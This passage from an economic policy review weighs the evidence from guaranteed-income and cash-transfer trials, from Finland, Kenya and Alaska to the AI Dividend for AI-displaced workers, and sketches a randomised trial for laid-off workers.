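Recipients' employment fell by 4.1 percentage points in Texas and Illinois and hardly changed in Germany, but the two results may not conflict. The uncertainty range for the American estimate runs from a fall of 1 point to a fall of 7, which covers most of the negative part of the German range. A gap of 4 points between two estimates this uncertain would arise by chance fairly often. Hours worked fell by almost the same amount in both trials.

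If the difference is real, the most likely explanation is that the trials enrolled different kinds of people. Only 58% of the Americans had a job at enrolment, and part of the gap in employment probably came from recipients who took longer to start one. The German trial had few people without work, so it mainly shows that young single people with steady jobs don't quit them because of three years of payments.

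The two groups may also have had different ways of working less. Low-paid Americans often can't set their own hours, so they may have to choose between a job as it is and no job. The German figures suggest that some recipients moved to part-time work. The size of the payment can't explain the smaller effect on work in Germany. A larger payment should reduce work more, and the German payment raised household income by 46% to 110%, compared with about 40% in Texas and Illinois.

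Recruitment is another possible reason. The German organisers advertised a basic income, and about half of the participants supported the idea. Participants knew the country was watching the trial, and some may have wanted to prove that recipients keep working. The recruitment letters in Texas and Illinois mentioned only "$50 or more" a month.

Like the American recipients, the German recipients did not use the money to find better jobs. They did not change jobs more often, contrary to what Bernhard and colleagues had expected. Recipients sent about one job application every six months, compared with 1.5 in the control group. They also did not become willing to accept noticeably lower pay, which matters because some critics fear that employers would use a basic income as an excuse to cut wages.

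Well-being improved more in Germany than in Texas and Illinois, where the gains had disappeared by the second year. Maximilian Kasy, one of the German trial's economists, and Lukas Lehner report in *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) that recipients had much better mental health and were more satisfied with their lives, and that a substantial share of these gains lasted after the payments ended. They think the German payment was large and predictable enough for people to change their lives.

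Predictability is a weak explanation for the difference, since the American payments were also fixed for three years. The size of the payments is a better one, because the German recipients of €1,200 lived alone, while the American households that received $1,000 had about three people on average. German recipients also started with more wealth and saved more, which could leave them with more money when the payments stopped. The average German participant had about €25,000 in wealth, whereas the median American household in the experiment had about $800 in financial assets.

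### Cash at moments of transition

Supporters of guaranteed income dispute that it reduces work. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on more than 40 American pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment, partly because full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of programmes. Like the average of 0.8, this count gives a small pilot as much weight as a large one. It also mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts.

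The results also depend on whether full-time jobs or all paid work is counted. The organisation cites Tacoma, Washington, where recipients were more likely than the control group to work full time at nearly every survey. Corinth and Mayhew's table, which counts any paid work, shows a fall of 8 points in Tacoma. These results can both be true if some people moved from several small jobs to one full-time job while others stopped working. But with 110 recipients, either result could also be due to chance.

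The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) accepts that many average effects are small or fade, but argues that cash does the most good at moments of transition, such as a birth, leaving prison or foster care, or losing a job. At those times bills arrive before income does, and a small setback can become a lasting one. A family that misses the rent after a layoff may lose its home, which makes it harder to find work. The report compares such cash to severance pay, which only a fraction of laid-off workers receive, most of them well paid.

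The best evidence that cash payments reduce homelessness comes from a randomised trial in Philadelphia with families on waiting lists for housing help. The city gave 301 households a monthly cash subsidy for rent, offered housing vouchers to 170 and gave 725 neither. Over two years, about 3 in 100 of the cash households became homeless, compared with about 7 in 100 of those that got neither. Vouchers seem to have worked about as well for the families who could use them, but a quarter of those offered one could not find a home to rent with it. These families had long been short of money for housing, though, which is a different problem from a sudden loss of income.

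The report's other examples are weaker. According to the report, homelessness fell from 13% to 1% among young people in New York who had left foster care and received $1,000 a month for a year. This figure compares the same 100 people before and after, and young people in a crisis often find housing within a year anyway. In the city's data, recipients and a comparison group used shelters at similarly low rates, according to an endnote.

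Looking for transitions after the fact is also risky, because when a trial shows no effect on average, researchers who check enough groups and outcomes will usually find one that improved. Landry mostly ignores subgroup results for this reason. For a fair test, researchers would choose people because they are going through a particular transition and state in advance what should improve.

*Right on Time* cites evidence from young parents in Baltimore, working families in Tacoma, Seattle residents who faced barriers to employment, and students with children in Santa Fe. None of these programmes chose people because they had just been laid off. The paper's argument is still plausible for such workers, since a fixed payment should matter most when income falls. But the argument is stronger for a payment that starts when somebody loses a job than for a UBI, which would send most of its money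 to people whose lives are stable.

### After the payments stop

When evaluators measured gains again after the payments ended, most had faded. In Shreveport, Louisiana, 110 single parents received $660 a month for a year, and their finances were no better than the control group's six months later. In Fresno, California, improvements in food security and debt shrank as the programme ended. Incomes in Oakland became steadier, but this did not clearly last after the payments stopped.

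Some effects appear to have outlasted the payments. In Baltimore, 130 parents aged 18 to 24 received $1,000 a month for two years. Economic Security Project reports that they applied for college or training at more than double the control group's rate, and that this difference lasted after the payments ended. Their food insecurity was also still 20 points lower six months later. In Los Angeles, recipients reported less violence from partners six months after the last payment, though the high dropout rate makes this uncertain. Applying for a course or leaving a violent partner can change a person's life after the payments end, whereas help with monthly bills stops when they do.

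Few trials have followed people for longer than six months. The UBI piloters network (2026) describes one exception, a follow-up of In Her Hands, which paid women on low incomes in Georgia $20,400 over two years. The researchers examined credit records for both groups about 18 months after the payments ended. These records include debts and missed payments even for women who no longer answer surveys.

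Nearly all of the recent American pilots added cash to whatever help people already received, so they did not test whether unconditional cash would be better for a laid-off worker than unemployment insurance. The Campbell Collaboration's review, *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries*, found only limited evidence that a guaranteed income improves people's circumstances more than existing conditional assistance does.

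## Trials with people who are out of work

In the typical American pilot, more than half of the recipients already had a job when their payments began. Finland ran the best-known trial of people chosen because they were unemployed. In January 2017 Kela, the national social insurance agency, began paying 2,000 people €560 a month for two years. It picked them at random from everyone aged 25 to 58 who had received unemployment benefit from the agency in November 2016. The other 173,000 or so stayed on ordinary benefits and served as the control group.

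### Finland: a benefit that people could keep

The trial avoided two problems that weaken the American pilots, self-selection and dropout. The law required the 2,000 participants to take part, so they were not volunteers. Researchers took employment data from official registers, so nobody could drop out of the main result.

The €560 was about what recipients had been getting in basic unemployment benefit after tax. People who stayed out of work therefore had almost the same income as before, but no longer had to look for a job to keep it. People who found a job kept the €560, tax-free, on top of their wage, which was worth 23% of the wage for a job that paid €2,400 a month. In their 2022 paper *Removing Welfare Traps*, Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen calculate that the share of a full-time wage that people effectively lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits fell by 23 percentage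 points.

In Texas and Illinois, the payments came on top of people's existing income, so the income effect gave them a reason to work less. In Finland, unemployed people got almost nothing extra unless they took a job, so economic theory predicts that they would work more.

In Finland's basic income trial, recipients worked only slightly more than the control group in 2017, averaging 49.6 days against 49.3. They also kept using employment services at a high rate, although the €560 monthly payment did not depend on it. One reason is that parents had to keep claiming ordinary unemployment benefit to get its child supplement, and that benefit came with the usual obligations.

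The first-year result counts against both the worry that unemployed people will stop looking for work if nobody checks on them and the idea that better financial incentives would get them back to work. Researchers at the University of Helsinki interviewed 81 participants, and some said the payment had made no difference to their work because there were still no jobs in the field they had trained for. Workers whose occupation had shrunk because of AI could be in the same position.

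### A rule change in the second year

Employment results looked better in the second year. Kela's final evaluation, published in 2020, reports that recipients worked 78 days on average between November 2017 and October 2018, compared with 72 in the control group. Employment improved more clearly among recipients with children.

But on 1 January 2018, the government introduced a rule called the activation model for people on ordinary unemployment benefits. They had to work at least 18 hours, earn a minimum amount from self-employment or spend five days in training or employment services in every 65 days of benefit (about three months). Otherwise the government cut their benefit by 4.65%, or roughly €30 a month, for the next 65 days.

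The rule affected the control group more than the recipients, so from then on the groups differed in their exposure to the rule as well as in the payment. The payment's true effect was larger than six days if the threat of a cut pushed people in the control group into jobs, and smaller if it pushed them into courses that delayed their return to work. Some recipients were also subject to the rule because they still claimed ordinary benefits, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

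The first-year estimate, which is close to zero, is therefore the more reliable of the two. The payment may have taken a year to have an effect, but the trial can't show this. Even if the payment caused the whole six-day difference, recipients still spent 287 days of that year without a job.

### Well-being and trust in Finland

Kela also surveyed both groups by telephone shortly before the payments ended. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average scores were:

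| | Recipients | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Trust in other people | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Trust in the legal system | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Trust in politicians | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Recipients who stayed out of work had little more money than the control group, so if the payment did make people more satisfied, much of the gain must have come from its certainty and from having fewer forms and obligations. A temporary rise in income cannot be the main cause here, though it could be in Texas and Illinois.

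However, only 31% of the recipients and 20% of the control group answered. There was no survey before the payments began, so nobody can check whether the respondents in the two groups were alike at the start. Recipients who were pleased with the scheme may have been more likely to answer, and the experiment was well known across the country. The better scores are plausible, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence on employment.

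The Finnish trial also missed most people who had just lost a steady job. In Finland those workers usually belong to an unemployment fund, which pays them a higher benefit linked to their old wage. The trial drew its sample from people paid by Kela, who had never been in a fund, had not worked long enough to qualify or had used up their entitlement. Most of them therefore had a weak connection to the labour market. An office worker who lost a good salary would face a much larger drop in income on €560 a month.

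### The AI Dividend

In late March 2026 two American organisations began paying people who had lost work because of AI. They were What We Will, which organises workers affected by new technology, and the AI Commons Project, which Gizmodo describes as a subsidiary of the non-profit Fund for Guaranteed Income. Their programme, the AI Dividend, pays up to $1,000 a month and offers training, mentoring and project work that participants can put on a résumé.

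The programme does not meet BIEN's definition of a basic income (BIEN, 2026), and the organisers agree. Nicholas Salazar, the fund's executive director, explained in Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026) that it is conditional, because it is only for displaced workers, and that it lasts between six and 12 months. Recipients can spend the money as they like.

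Press reports of the programme's size seem to conflict, mainly because they count different things:

| Reported figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 25 to 50 people | The planned size of the first paid group in March |
| Nearly 50 people | The paid group in late May |
| About 270 former Oracle workers | Laid-off workers whom the organisers support in other ways |
| $300,000 | The money in hand |
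| $3 million | The amount the organisers hope to pay out over a year |

What We Will's own page does not mention the payments, so it does not settle these figures. It describes the group's training and support programmes as still in development and says that the group is seeking funding. A total of $300,000 would have given 270 people about $1,100 each, or one month's payment, so it could not have paid all of them for longer. Oracle made its cuts on 31 March, after the first payments had gone out, so the first recipients cannot have come from that layoff.

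The $300,000 would pay 25 people $1,000 a month for a year, or 50 people for six months, with nothing left for staff or training. This may be why the launch announcement promised a year of payments and Salazar later spoke of six to 12 months. The $3 million would pay 250 people for a year. Business Insider reported that the programme "will distribute" that sum, but according to the announcement quoted by BIEN, the organisers meant to raise it by pressing the major AI companies to contribute. Neither account names a company that has done so. According to Gizmodo, Amodei has called UBI "better than nothing" but would prefer a society in which everyone can contribute.

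### Who gets the AI Dividend

The programme is open to anyone who has lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI, not only to people who have been laid off. Staff at the AI Commons Project assess applicants and admit them on a rolling basis, according to a passage from Brian Merchant's newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, reposted by the forum user porcoesphino. According to de Boer's *Laid Off by AI?*, they choose recipients from surveys in which applicants describe how AI has disrupted their work. Many of the first recipients were low-income tech workers because, according to Kaitlin Cort, the founder of What We Will, AI had hit software engineering so hard. Cort told Merchant that the programme was also for call centre workers, copywriters, journalists, data annotators and artists.

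It is hard to tell whether AI caused any one person's job loss. Dean Grey, one of the recipients, was a trucker who retrained through several coding bootcamps and had a short contract in the tech industry. Since it ended, Grey has sent hundreds of applications without finding a job. AI may have reduced entry-level openings. Business Insider cites a finding by the investment firm SignalFire that large tech companies hired over 50% fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2019, but interest rates and the industry's pandemic hiring boom also changed the market between those years. Cort says many of the Oracle workers spent years on old Java code and lack the skills employers now want, a problem that can affect laid-off engineers in any period of fast technical change.

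None of the published accounts describes a control group, and the organisers do not seem to have published any results. They intend to collect data on how the money affects recipients and, according to de Boer, to follow them through 2027. Without a control group, if most recipients have jobs by then, nobody will be able to say how many would have found one anyway. Staff chose the recipients, who may therefore differ from other applicants. The recipients also get cash, training and mentoring together, so the data can't show which of these helped. Grey praised the cheques but also valued the structure, guidance and sense of community.

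The AI Dividend is a small relief programme rather than an experiment. It is meant to help participants move into another job, and Salazar argues that people facing homelessness can't invest in retraining without money to live on. That argument is close to the case Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes against a UBI. Luck wants governments to expand unemployment insurance and spend their limited money on those who need it most. Salazar and Luck both support targeted help and differ mainly over its form.

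Another new effort besides the AI Dividend began in 2026. In June, ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) covered the launch of a bipartisan non-profit that aims to help Americans who lose work to AI adapt and have jobs.

### The Google-funded programmes in the Bay Area

In October 2026 The New York Times published a story based on a year spent with people in Google-funded cash programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area, which paid them about $1,300 a month for one year. The reporter, Eli Tan, told Marketplace that AI leaders' talk of basic income had prompted the story. But the recipients already depended on social services, and the programmes had not chosen them because they had lost jobs, to AI or otherwise.

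One of them, whom Marketplace calls Ms. Weeks, lived in Santa Cruz with her 14-month-old son and was enrolled in community college. About two months into the payments, her grandfather died in Tennessee. Her mother and sister, who had lived with him, needed a new home and moved in with her, sleeping on an air mattress and the couch. Money meant for two people was now supporting four, at about $325 a month each. A survey question about gifts and loans to relatives, like the one asked in Texas and Illinois, could easily miss this kind of help.

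Tan was impressed by "little things that really don't show up anywhere in economic data", such as taking a child to a birthday party at an amusement park. These stories help explain why recipients value the payments, but they can't show what would have happened without the money. Tan also did not select the families to represent everyone in the programmes.

Google's interest in cash payments in the region began with homelessness. In *Three years in*, Schurr (2022) announced more than $10 million over three years for local non-profits to test whether cash helps people experiencing homelessness find and keep a home. One project planned to pay 100 households in Oakland, and another was for young adults. J-PAL North America's *BAE Incubator partner series, part five* reports that a related scheme to help local charities design trials led to one pilot and two randomised evaluations.

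*Bay Area Thriving Families* (Ellen, 2023) is the registration for one of these evaluations, which runs until the end of 2028. The researchers plan to recruit 400 to 450 homeless families with children, all of whom get help finding a home and a rent subsidy for up to 24 months. After 18 months, a randomly chosen half also get $1,000 a month for a year, so the cash continues after the rent subsidy stops. The researchers will measure employment, but with about 225 families in each group, they could reliably detect only a change of roughly 13 percentage points or more.

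The timing is most relevant to job loss because families whose subsidy ends face a sudden drop in support, much as laid-off workers do when their unemployment insurance runs out after 26 weeks. The trial will show whether overlapping payments make that drop easier to cope with.

### Gig workers in Ann Arbor

Unemployment insurance leaves out many gig and self-employed workers, and a pilot in Ann Arbor, Michigan, was designed for them. It paid 100 people on low incomes $528 a month for two years, ending in December 2025, and compared them with 100 similar workers who got no payments. The city used federal pandemic recovery money and a grant from a local foundation. In *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*, Shaw puts the total cost at $1.6 million, of which payments would account for about $1.27 million.

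Of the 86 recipients who answered questions about their spending, 68% spent some of the money on food, 60% on household supplies and personal care, and half on housing. Yet after a year, the University of Michigan researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in food security, housing stability or access to utilities. Between 58% and 61% of each group had trouble affording food, compared with 37% of lower-income households nationally.

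Rebeccah Sokol, one of the lead researchers, thinks that people spread the $528 over so many needs that no single one improved much. The pilot was also too small to detect most improvements. With 100 people in each group, food insecurity among recipients would have had to fall by about 19 points, nearly to the national figure, for the pilot to detect the change reliably. The researchers expect to publish a full report by the end of 2026.

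In interviews, recipients described the payment as a small buffer for when a client paid late. This is a weaker form of the insurance a displaced worker needs. But the recipients were still working, with incomes that went up and down, and the pilot did not select them for having lost their work.

### A trial for laid-off workers

None of these programmes gives money to people who have recently been laid off and compares them with similar people who get only unemployment insurance. Such a trial could recruit people when they first claim unemployment insurance, since state offices already hold their names, previous wages and the relevant dates. Researchers could also find participants through the public notices that large American employers must file before mass layoffs. What We Will already monitors these notices to find workers at risk.

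The researchers could record each person's old occupation and state in advance that they would compare people from occupations highly exposed to AI with the rest. This would show whether displaced copywriters and programmers respond differently from, say, builders, without the difficult judgements that staff at the AI Dividend have to make about whether AI caused a layoff.

Chance would then assign people to one of three groups:

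1. The first group gets ordinary unemployment insurance and a small fee for answering surveys.
2. The second gets ordinary unemployment insurance plus $1,000 a month for two years, whether or not they find work.
3. The third gets ordinary unemployment insurance plus $1,000 a month for up to two years, but only while they are out of work.

Comparing the second group with the first would show what a guaranteed income adds to the existing system. Comparing the second with the third would test the main argument for an unconditional payment. People in both groups would have the same income while unemployed, but only those in the second could take a job without losing the $1,000. If they found work much faster, the extra cost of continuing to pay people who have jobs might be justified. If they didn't, a longer unemployment benefit would give the same protection at a lower cost.

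Replacing unemployment insurance with the payment, as Finland replaced its basic benefit, would be harder to defend. A worker who had earned $40,000 a year would give up about $1,670 a month for six months and get $1,000 instead. If every group kept the insurance and states agreed not to count the payments as income, nobody would be worse off for taking part. The Texas and Illinois team needed a new state law to make a similar promise.

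Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes a similar division for policy. Workers displaced by AI would get extended unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, while everybody would get a small cash payment that could grow if jobs became permanently scarce. A fourth group in the trial could get wage insurance. The researchers could also offer training and mentoring to a random half of each group to separate the effects of cash and training, which the AI Dividend combines.

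The trial would have to be large. Suppose 60% of laid-off workers have a new job after a year, and the researchers want to be able to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between any two groups. The number of people needed in each is:

n = 2.8² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.6 and d = 0.05, that comes to about 1,500 people per group, or 4,500 in the three main groups. Two years of payments to the second group would cost $36 million. If people in the third group were out of work for about eight months, as in the Texas and Illinois control group, their payments would cost about $12 million. The $48 million total is 16 times the AI Dividend's fundraising goal, but less than the $60 million the Texas and Illinois team once expected to spend.

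State wage records would show when people returned to work, what they earned compared with their old job and whether they had changed industry. Credit records would show missed rent, mortgage and loan payments. These outcomes matter more than the employment rate alone, because most pilots count somebody who takes the first available job at half their old salary as a success. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) doubted that unemployment insurance lasts long enough for people to retrain for another industry. The trial could test this by comparing how many people in each group retrained.

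People lose their jobs at different times, so the payments would start in different months. Staggered starts would help to separate the effect of the second year of payments from the effect of a changing economy, which the Texas and Illinois design could not do. They would also partly protect the trial against a change in the rules like Finland's. American governments often extend unemployment benefits in a recession, which would make the first group's support more generous halfway through. The researchers could still compare people in the same state who had lost their jobs in the same month.

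A harder problem is that participants may compete with one another for jobs. Suppose an insurer replaces most of its claims staff in one city, and 300 of them apply for the same 50 vacancies. If those who receive payments search less, some of the jobs they would have taken will go to people in the control group. The payments would then appear to reduce employment, even though 50 people would be hired either way. Researchers could check for this by paying a tenth of newly unemployed people in some areas and half in others, then comparing how quickly those who don't receive payments find jobs in each.

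## Payments to whole communities and permanent payments

Even a large trial of laid-off workers would pay only a small share of the people in any area, and it would stop after a couple of years. Like the earlier pilots, it would miss changes in local prices, wages and hiring, including any jobs created by extra spending that offset the income effect. It also could not show how people behave when they know the money will last.

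A permanent payment is worth far more than a temporary one. At $1,000 a month, a person receives $36,000 over three years and $480,000 over 40. Someone who can count on the larger sum might give up work for good or start a business that takes several years to become profitable, so theory alone can't predict the result.

Testing payments to whole communities in a rich country would be expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to every adult in one American town of 10,000 adults would cost $120 million a year, and a trial would need many towns. Most of the evidence therefore comes from places with oil or casino money, or from poor countries where a small sum buys much more.

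### Alaska's dividend

In the 1970s Alaska's legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million from oil. Voters responded by setting up the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil royalties and is now a model for financing a national basic income. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund's returns. The dividend was $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) puts the average at about $1,500 per person in 2010 dollars, or nearly $4,000 per household. That is about 7% of what Alaskans earn from work.

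Alaska has no control group because everyone in the state gets the dividend. Jones and Marinescu built one from other states using a technique called synthetic control. They weighted the states so that their average matched Alaska from 1977 to 1981 on employment, age, sex, education and industry. For employment, the mix was Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. Before the dividend began, 63.9% of people aged 16 or over had a job in both Alaska and this "synthetic Alaska". Any gap that opened after 1982 is the estimated effect of the dividend, provided nothing else set Alaska apart.

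Employment in Alaska was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic version of the state between 1982 and 2014, with a confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3. To see how large a gap chance could produce, the researchers repeated the procedure 1,836 times, covering every state and many different years, as if a dividend had started there and then. The gap was larger than Alaska's in 94% of these runs.

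The share of Alaskans working part time was 1.8 percentage points (17%) higher, and the increase seems to have been largest among married women. Some people may have cut their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job instead of not working. This result is less secure because it depends on which states Alaska is compared with. When Jones and Marinescu used the same mix of states for both employment and part-time work, employment was 3.2 points higher in Alaska and the increase in part-time work was no longer statistically significant. When they compared Alaska with Washington alone, the increase in part-time work almost disappeared.

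They then calculated what the dividend should have done. In a study of lottery winners, a prize of $140,000 lowered employment by 2 points. A lifetime of dividends is worth about $119,000 to a household, which implies a fall of 1.7 points from the income effect. For the effect of local spending, they used this formula:

change in employment rate = 0.69 × 0.5 × 1.9 × $1,495 / $100,000 ≈ 0.010

This calculation assumes that Alaskans spend half of the dividend, that 69% of that spending stays in the state, and that each $100,000 of spending creates 1.9 jobs. This effect alone would raise employment by 1.0 point, and the two effects together predict a fall of 0.7 points.

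Jones and Marinescu think local spending offset most or all of the income effect, because employment fell in industries that sell outside Alaska but hardly changed in those that serve local customers. However, their comparison states matched Alaska poorly on these measures. The confidence interval for total employment also includes a fall of 1.7 points, which is what they would expect if the spending created no jobs. Alaska's experience is good evidence that a modest permanent payment does not cause a large fall in employment, but only weak evidence that it creates jobs. The payments in Texas and Illinois were about three times as large per household.

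Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians receive a permanent, unconditional share of casino profits. Jones and Marinescu cite a 2010 study by Akee and colleagues that found no effect on how much recipients worked. Recipients are a small part of the local population, so the study is evidence about the effect of permanent payments on recipients, but not on a whole economy. The casino's jobs could also hide a small fall in willingness to work.

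### Twelve years, two years or a lump sum

The long experiment in Kenya, which GiveDirectly runs, was designed to separate the effect of having money from the effect of expecting more. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, describe how they randomly divided 295 villages in two poor counties into four groups:

- In 44 villages, every adult gets $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for 12 years.
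- In 80 villages, every adult got the same amount for two years.
- In 71 villages, every adult got a lump sum of about $500, in two instalments.
- In 100 villages, nobody got anything.

The daily amount covers basic food and perhaps some health care and education. It was equal to about 60% of the average household's recorded income but a much smaller share of its recorded spending, because surveys in poor areas record more spending than income.

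The researchers surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020, shortly before the two-year payments ended. By then, adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount, so the villages with 12-year and two-year payments differed only in what people expected to receive later.

People in the 12-year villages did not work less overall, but they did less paid work on other people's farms and more work for themselves. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25% and their combined net revenue nearly doubled, mostly because of shops. Wages for farm and building work rose, and people from outside the villages seem to have filled the jobs that recipients left.

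The lump sums did at least as well as the 12-year payments, while the two-year payments led to fewer new businesses than either. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the large sum needed to open a shop. People with a lump sum can pay it immediately, and people expecting 12 years of income have good reason to save for it. Recipients in the 12-year villages paid much more into savings clubs, whose members take turns to collect the pot. The 12-year payments are worth far more in total than the lump sum, as the economist Andrew Zeitlin pointed out to Michigan Public (2023), so the comparison suggests that receiving money all at once has an advantage.

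The number of businesses differed by a statistically significant amount between the lump-sum and two-year villages but not, by the usual standard, between the 12-year and two-year villages. It is therefore plausible but unproven that a long promise changes behaviour. The lump sums reduced depression by only about half as much as the 12-year payments, perhaps because people who had invested their money had nothing more to fall back on. For laid-off workers, a lump sum might be better for starting a business and a monthly payment better for peace of mind.

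The pandemic then tested the payments in a general slump. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) found in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* that recipients were less likely than the control group to be hungry, ill or depressed, though the differences were modest. But recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when customers disappeared. The slump coincided with the lean season for farming, which may explain part of the loss.

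Kenya is not unusual among poorer countries. A review of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries found that recipients worked more on average, according to the abstract reproduced in Knight (2026), *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, whereas recipients in the larger American trials worked less. In a poor village, cash can pay for the tools or stock someone needs to become self-employed. Most workers in rich countries are employees, and a lack of tools or stock is not what keeps them out of a job.

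### Where the $2.50 estimate comes from

Supporters of cash payments often cite an estimate by Dennis Egger, an economist at Oxford, that every dollar generates about $2.50 in local economic activity. Knight (2026) repeats it in an article about Malawi, *The World’s Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*, but the figure comes from a different GiveDirectly programme in Kenya. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. Each payment equalled about 75% of a recipient household's annual spending. Paul Niehaus, who worked on both Kenyan studies, co-founded GiveDirectly.

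To vary how much money reached each area, the researchers randomly divided groups of neighbouring villages into two sets. They paid poor households in two-thirds of the villages in one set and one-third of the villages in the other. Comparing areas that received more cash with those that received less showed how the money affected people who were not paid.

Eighteen months after the payments began, households that got nothing were spending 13% more, about the same increase as recipients. Business revenue was 65% higher in villages that received payments and 48% higher in villages that didn't. Average prices rose by 0.1%, and by less than 1% even in the months when the most cash arrived.

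The researchers first made a rough estimate of the total. A recipient spent about 76 cents of each dollar on goods and services produced nearby. The people who earned those 76 cents spent 76% of them locally in turn, and so on:

0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

They then measured the increase in local output over 29 months directly, and got $2.58 per dollar using spending data and $2.47 using income data. The standard error is $1.39, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no extra output to about $5 per dollar. The study's best single estimate is $2.50, but it shouldn't be assumed to apply elsewhere.

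Prices stayed low probably because many businesses had idle capacity. Most had one worker, the owner, and the average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends most of the day waiting can grind twice as much grain without hiring anyone. Total hours worked hardly changed. About two-thirds of the extra local income came as business profits, and most of the rest came as wages.

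Later models suggest smaller effects. *Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024) models small firms that often have spare capacity because they can't hire a fraction of a worker. For the same Kenyan programme, the model predicts $1.50 of extra output per dollar paid out and price rises of 1.3%. The effect on output is smaller in busy towns, where firms reach capacity sooner and raise prices instead.

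### Malawi's one-off payments

GiveDirectly's largest programme is under way in two poor rural districts of Malawi. The charity expects to enrol about 120,000 households by the end of 2026, each of which gets a one-off payment. GiveDirectly's *We know cash transfers improve lives. Can they transform entire economies?* (2026) puts the total payments at about 85% of a year's output in the areas that receive them. The charity calculates that the equivalent in the United States would be $114,000 for every adult. One-off payments aren't a basic income, but the programme is a tough test of whether a large inflow of cash raises prices.

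The payment is roughly a year's income, though estimates vary. Knight gives about $700 per adult, close to a year of output per person. Egger, Graff and colleagues (2024), in *High-Frequency Engel and Supply Curves in General Equilibrium*, gave a figure of 125% of annual household income for an earlier amount of $550. Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, put it at 70% to 100%.

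Residents of Kamala, a village that received money in February, have bought the area's first refrigerator and now sell chilled water. They have also opened a food stall, a rest house and a makeshift cinema that charges 12 cents a ticket. It is unclear whether these businesses will last once the villagers have spent the cash.

A randomised trial should answer that. Egger, Mughogho and Walker (2025) registered its design, which covers about 900 villages and 400,000 people in Chiradzulu district, in *The General Equilibrium Effects of Large Universal Cash Transfers in Malawi*. In July 2026 Egger, Henning and colleagues (2026) set out how they would measure the effects on households in the first two years, but there are no results yet. In an earlier programme in Khongoni, the cash was as large as the whole local economy, yet GiveDirectly reports from its own data that prices rose by only about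 1% compared with surrounding areas.

Kim and VanVuren have published a forecast that the trial can test. Their model, fitted to data collected before the payments, predicts between $1.10 and $1.50 of extra output per dollar in Malawi. This is lower than Kenya's figure for two reasons. Malawian villages buy many of their supplies from outside, so more of the money leaves. The model also predicts that people will leave their fields to open stalls and compete for the same customers, which lowers farm output without raising total sales. If this second effect is strong, counting new businesses would exaggerate what the cash has achieved.

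### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands began paying a national basic income in November 2025 to every citizen living in the country, whatever their age or income. Johnson reports in *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’* that the first quarterly payment was $201.92 and that the money comes from a trust fund the US government set up under a treaty. The government hopes to slow emigration, according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*. A year's payments total about $800, which is roughly a tenth of the country's output per person and less than one month's payment in Texas and Illinois.

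About 33,000 people registered for the first payment, and RNZ reported that nearly 40,000 would get the second. Johnson reports in *Enra bump up* that the amount fell to about $160. The government was probably dividing a fixed sum, since the first quarter's total split among 40,000 people comes to $167 each. The president then used $3.2 million from the World Bank to raise the next payments as fuel and food became more expensive. A household facing a job loss would want a payment that doesn't depend on how many others sign up or on a foreign lender.

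In May 2026 the government paid out $8.2 million. Johnson's *Enra payments were made at the ECC Gym on March 27* describes a boom in consumer spending after earlier payments, but nobody seems to have published a study of the effects on work or prices. Because there is no control group inside the country, researchers would have to compare it with other places, as they did for Alaska, and few countries resemble a group of Pacific islands. The Lowy Institute notes that the scheme leaves the country dependent on outside decisions and investment markets.

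### Which findings would hold in a rich country

The payments differ greatly in size and in who funds them:

| Scheme | Payment | Size relative to income | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | About $1,500 per person a year | About 7% of earnings from work | Returns on an oil fund |
| Kenya, regular payments | $0.75 per adult a day for 2 or 12 years | About 60% of recorded household income | Donors |
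| Kenya, one-off payments | About $1,000 per poor household | 75% of a year's household spending | Donors |
| Malawi | $550 to $700 per adult, once | Roughly a year's household income | Donors |
| Marshall Islands | $160 to $200 per person a quarter | Roughly a tenth of output per person | Trust fund and World Bank |

In every case, the money came from outside the local economy or from natural resources. A national basic income funded by taxes would reduce some households' spending while increasing others', so it would boost demand less. It could still raise demand overall, because people on low incomes spend more of each extra dollar than rich people do.

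Lasting payments have not by themselves made large numbers of people stop working in Alaska, among the Cherokee or in Kenya, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. But Alaska's dividend is too small to show what $12,000 a year would do, and a Kenyan farm worker on a very low income still has strong reasons to earn more.

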